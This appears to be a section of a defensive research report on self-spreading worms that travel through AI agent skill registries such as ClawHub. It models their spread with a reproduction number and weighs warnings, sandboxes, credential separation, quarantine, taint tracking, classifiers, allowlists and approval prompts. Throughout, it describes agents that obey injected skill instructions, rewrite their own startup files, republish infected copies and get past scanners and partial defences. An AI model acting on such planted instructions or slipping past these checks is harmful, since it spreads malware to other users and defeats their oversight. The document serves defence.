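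## Agent designs that lower the reproduction number

Once a skill is on somebody's machine, the registry has little control over it. The people who build and run agents decide whether an agent follows the skill's instructions, what it remembers of them, and whether it can use a publishing login. In the formula R = a × m × λ × T × c, their choices mostly change the chance that an infected agent publishes (a) and conversion (c).

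### Written warnings

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. *AgentWorm* collected warnings that OpenClaw users had published and added them to the files that govern an agent's behaviour. The mildest version advised general caution. A stricter one added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data and never instructions. The strictest also forbade the agent to change its own configuration when a message, web page or skill told it to.

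| Warning | Worm succeeded, all routes | Worm succeeded, skill route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 81% |
| General caution | 55% | 65% |
| Outside content is data | 53% | 75% |
| Never change your own configuration | 37% | 50% |

The skill route had only 60 trials per warning, so the rise from 65% to 75% may be due to chance. If the strictest warning lowered c in the worked example by the same proportion as it lowered success on the skill route, R would fall from 2 to about 1.2. The warning often failed because it ended up in the same file as the worm's instructions. The model gave both equal weight and tended to follow the one with more concrete steps. Few people use a warning this strict. The paper reports it in fewer than five of 393 community templates in one passage and in none of them in another.

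A warning can work much better if it describes the attack. In *EVOMAL*, Wu and colleagues told agents not to copy a particular kind of boilerplate from the skills they read. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of tasks in which the agent wrote an infected skill fell from 41.8% to 0.7%. In the main tests, that share stayed below 2% for all six models, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. General advice to be careful left the share at 30–31%. The specific warning also worked against several reworded attacks, but the researchers did not test an attacker who had read the warning and optimized a skill against it.

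A rule against following a skill's instructions to publish anything would be similarly specific, and it would apply however those instructions were worded. None of these studies tested such a rule.

### Silent carriers

OpenClaw can also block an agent from running shell commands, or allow only those on an approved list. *AgentWorm* tested this restriction and, separately, a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a container.

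| Setting | Agent stored the worm | Harmful action ran | Agent passed the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands blocked or limited | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Tools in a sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped every harmful action but hardly affected the spread, because the agents could still edit their startup files with a separate tool and send messages. The paper reports no successful attacks here, but the agents had become silent carriers, passing on the infection without taking harmful actions.

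If R fell in proportion to the passing-on rate, it would drop only from 2 to 1.84. It could even rise, because symptoms often prompt people to investigate. If fewer victims complained and moderators therefore took three days instead of two to remove a listing, R would be about 2.8.

In *EVOMAL*, by contrast, one filter kept all the copies out of the library by rejecting infected skills when the agent tried to save them. But the agent had already run the code, and 49 of 153 harmful payloads still reached the researchers' test server. A defence's effect on harm is therefore a poor guide to its effect on R.

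Blocking commands might do more against a self-publishing skill than it did against *AgentWorm*, because people usually publish to ClawHub with a command-line tool, while sending chat messages doesn't require a command line. An agent without a command line couldn't use that tool, but it might reach the registry another way, such as through a browser. The restriction would also disable many legitimate skills, since 58% of the ClawHub skills that Xiong and Zhang could read appeared to involve operating system commands.

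### Whether the sandbox result carries over

The sandbox worked because it discarded the agent's file changes at the end of each session. The worm couldn't alter the real startup file, so when the agent next started, it had nothing to run or pass on. The researchers ran only five trials per model for each combination of route and payload, but they point out that this result follows from how the container works and does not depend on the model's behavior.

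A self-publishing skill wouldn't need to alter the startup file, because the user has already installed it and the agent could publish a copy in the session when it first reads the instructions. A skill worm would spread by publishing, whereas Zha and Wang's worm spread by sending messages. When they changed the permissions on one of their platforms, their worm still spread but no longer persisted if agents couldn't write files, and it persisted but didn't spread if agents could write files but not send messages.

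A sandbox would stop a skill worm only if it blocked access to the publishing login or the registry. *AgentWorm* did not test either restriction. OpenClaw's *Configuration* has separate settings for the folders a sandbox can see and the network it can use, so two users who have both turned on the sandbox may have very different protection.

OpenClaw calls its own sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". The program's main process runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool that the user has allowed to run with elevated access. Anthropic says that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

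### How many people use a sandbox

*AgentWorm* reports a search of GitHub on 27 April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files, done to see how many people use these protections. The search found 104 files in 88 repositories, including 36 backups of configurations that people had run and 14 files from active deployments. None of these 50 had the sandbox on or restricted commands. Many of the owners had thought about security, since 29 of the 36 backups required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't protect against a skill the owner has installed.

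The 50 files were not a random sample. If they had been, the true share of users with a sandbox would probably be below 7%. But people who put their configuration on GitHub may be less careful than others, and companies with strict security rules are unlikely to do it at all.

The survey may also have checked the wrong section of the configuration. The paper places the sandbox setting under tools, but OpenClaw's guide places it under agents. A search of only the tools section would have missed sandboxes that were on. Low use is still plausible, because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

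### Keeping publishing credentials away from the agent

An agent that can't publish can't spread a worm through a registry, whatever it reads. Withholding publishing credentials from agents therefore lowers *a* directly, even if nobody recognizes a skill as malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) notes that a skill can use only the agent's own privileges.

Most users can stay logged out of the registry, because OpenClaw doesn't need a login to install skills. People who do publish could use a separate account or machine on which no agent runs, or a small separate program could hold the login and publish only what its owner has confirmed. Hiding the token from the agent isn't enough if a publishing tool on the same machine is already logged in, because the agent could run that tool without seeing the token, much as the Samy worm used its victims' open sessions.

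Suppose four fifths of the agents with publishing authority lose it, and those agents are typical of the group. Then *a* falls from 5% to 1%, and an R of 2 falls to 0.4. R falls much less if the agents that can still publish belong to the people with popular skills. In the earlier example where maintainers have the popular listings, taking publishing authority from every casual user's agent would lower R only from 7.4 to 7.0.

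Maintainers also have the best reason to object, since some want an agent to write, test and release their skills without waiting for them. They could publish each release themselves from elsewhere after the agent prepares it, but an infected agent could hide a copy of the worm in the files. Read-only skill folders reduce this risk. Docker, which makes container software, gives its agent sandboxes read-only access to a shared store of skills by default. But one sandbox with write access can change the skills that all the others load.

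For programming agents, separating the registry login may not be enough, because some can start a release just by changing a project's code repository.

### Controlling what an agent reads again

An infection lasts because an agent keeps reading something it has stored, such as a skill, a startup file or a memory. An agent's design could handle each of these in ways that lower c or shorten the time in which an infected agent might publish.

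The simplest change is to load a skill's full instructions only when a task calls for them. Hermes Agent does this, and *AgentWorm* succeeded less often there than on OpenClaw. Hermes also scans skills at installation. Its scanner blocked the original malicious skills every time, but it passed all the versions that the researchers adapted in response. Loading on demand helps most with skills that people install but seldom use, and it would barely slow a worm in a skill that its users need every day.

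*EVOMAL* proposes a stricter rule for agents that write their own skills. New skills go into quarantine, where no agent can find them until a curator signs them with a key that agents don't have. Wu and colleagues prove that infected copies would then almost never be read again, whichever model the agents use. They assume that nobody can forge the signature and that no quarantined skill is released or reaches an agent by another path. They did not test the system experimentally.

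The gate wouldn't prevent the original malicious skill from infecting agents if it was already in the library. It would also stop agents from building on their own work unless the curator released some of their skills. The guarantee would then depend on the curator's judgment. If the curator mistakenly signed 10% of infected copies, an R of 2 would fall to 0.2, unless an attacker found a version that the curator always signed.

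Zha and Wang developed a broader defence, which tracks untrusted text through an agent's files. The software around the model labels everything that comes from outside, as well as anything the model writes after reading it. It then enforces four rules:

- The agent can't change the startup files that set its identity and policies.
- A labelled file can't go back to the model while the model still has risky powers, such as running commands.
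- Notes enter trusted memory only in a fixed format that leaves no room for free-form instructions.
- After reading outside content, the agent can summarize and analyse it but needs approval for risky actions.

This defence blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of their three platforms. They do not report how many trials they ran or how much the defence slowed the agents. They report that ordinary work continued, but not how often the rules blocked something legitimate.

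They also prove that no worm of this type can persist if the software checks every relevant read and every risky action and never loses a label. The result follows almost directly from those assumptions. Building agent software that satisfies them is the hard part, especially where programs can read and write files without going through the agent's own tools.

The fourth rule would be drastic for skills. A skill from a public registry is outside content, so an agent that had read one would need approval to publish, and *a* would depend on how often people approved. But the agent would also need approval to run commands or send messages, which many skills are meant to do. A narrower rule might remove only the agent's ability to publish. Most users should lose little under that rule, though it would not prevent other harm.

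### Screening memory

A check on what enters memory would be easier to add. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an off-the-shelf classifier on lists of memories saved during its simulations. The classifier flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 lists with a harmless instruction, such as a user's request to confirm the total before placing an order.

The researchers then asked the classifier whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to four of 24, and the classifier still caught every infected list from the main attack. In a separate test of the original question, it missed four of five false beliefs, which could mislead an assistant but contained no instructions to spread anything or take any other action.

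The researchers scored memories from finished runs and did not repeat the outbreaks with the classifier on, so its effect on R is unknown. Against a skill worm, the classifier may help only with infections that would otherwise survive in memory after the user deletes the skill. The reworded question wouldn't work for the skills themselves, because every third-party skill contains instructions from someone other than the user.

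### Limiting outbound connections

An allowlist restricts an agent to approved internet addresses. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, its sandboxes block all outbound web traffic unless a rule permits it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that OpenClaw agents can, by default, fetch pages from any public site.

An allowlist would have blocked the attacker's service, which renewed the attack in that study's main experiments. In a separate experiment without the service, on a different model, an average of 21% of assistants still acquired both the attacker's goal and the instructions to spread it, compared with 32–73% in the main experiments.

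An agent needs to reach the registry to install and update skills, so the registry will probably be on its network allowlist. If the allowlist checks only addresses, it can't distinguish downloads from uploads, so it won't block a skill worm from uploading itself to the registry. Fetching skills through an intermediary that can read from the registry but not publish to it would be safer. Programming agents have the same problem with GitHub, where reading code and changing it can involve the same site.

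### Approval and fatigue

Agent software can ask a person for approval before it installs a skill, which lowers λ, or before it publishes one, which lowers *a* even on a registry that requires no confirmation. Both checks depend on how carefully the person reviews each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

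Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test, according to Hyrax, a company that wrote about Anthropic's results. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If owners caught unwanted skill releases at the average rate, an R of 2 would fall only to 1.7. At the 5% rate, it would be 1.9.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This supports Anthropic's decision to let software review commands by default on several of its plans, although Anthropic is reporting on its own product. With an 89% block rate, R would fall to 0.22. But many users want to publish skills, so a classifier may let a publish command through more often than an obviously destructive one. Like a registry's scanner, it may also pass nearly all copies of a worm or nearly none.

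People seem to pay more attention when a prompt is less routine. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, and concludes that they read plans carefully, though they may also reject plans because they wanted something else done. Still, most users install skills far less often than their agents run commands, and publish skills even less often, so prompting only for those two actions should cause less fatigue.

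Too many approval prompts can leave users less protected. *AgentWorm* cites one OpenClaw operator who spent 20–30 minutes a day on approvals and then downgraded. In another report, a user who permanently approved one harmless command had unintentionally approved the whole command shell. A sandbox reduces the need for prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Many users will probably leave it off because of that effort.

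### A budget for R

Several modest measures can together achieve what none of them could alone. Suppose that R is 2 and every agent gets three protections. A prompt before each installation lowers λ by 30%, a specific warning lowers c by 30%, and better separation of credentials lowers *a* by 30%. If they work independently,

R = 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.69.

With only two of the three, R would be 0.98, which leaves almost no margin for error.

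| Situation | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures work independently on every agent | 2 × 0.7³ | 0.69 |
| Two of the three always fail together | 2 × 0.7² | 0.98 |
| All three always fail together | 2 × 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Half of agents have all three and half have none | 2 × (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) | 1.34 |

Measures can fail together. A written warning and an automatic classifier both rely on a language model to recognize a suspicious request, so wording that gets past one may well get past the other. A bug in the agent software could disable several protections at once. The measures may also protect the same agents. If three measures each made the same 30% of agents completely safe, the second and third would add nothing, and R would be 1.4.

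Partial adoption has a similar effect. With three independent measures, R rises above one once about 24% of agents have none of them. Protections that users have to find and configure are unlikely to reach the other 76%, so developers' choice of defaults may matter more than the strength of any one measure.

The number of reductions needed also depends on the starting value of R. Three reductions of 30% bring R below one only if it starts below about 2.9. In the example with maintainers, where R is 7.4, it would take six such reductions, all independent and present on every agent.
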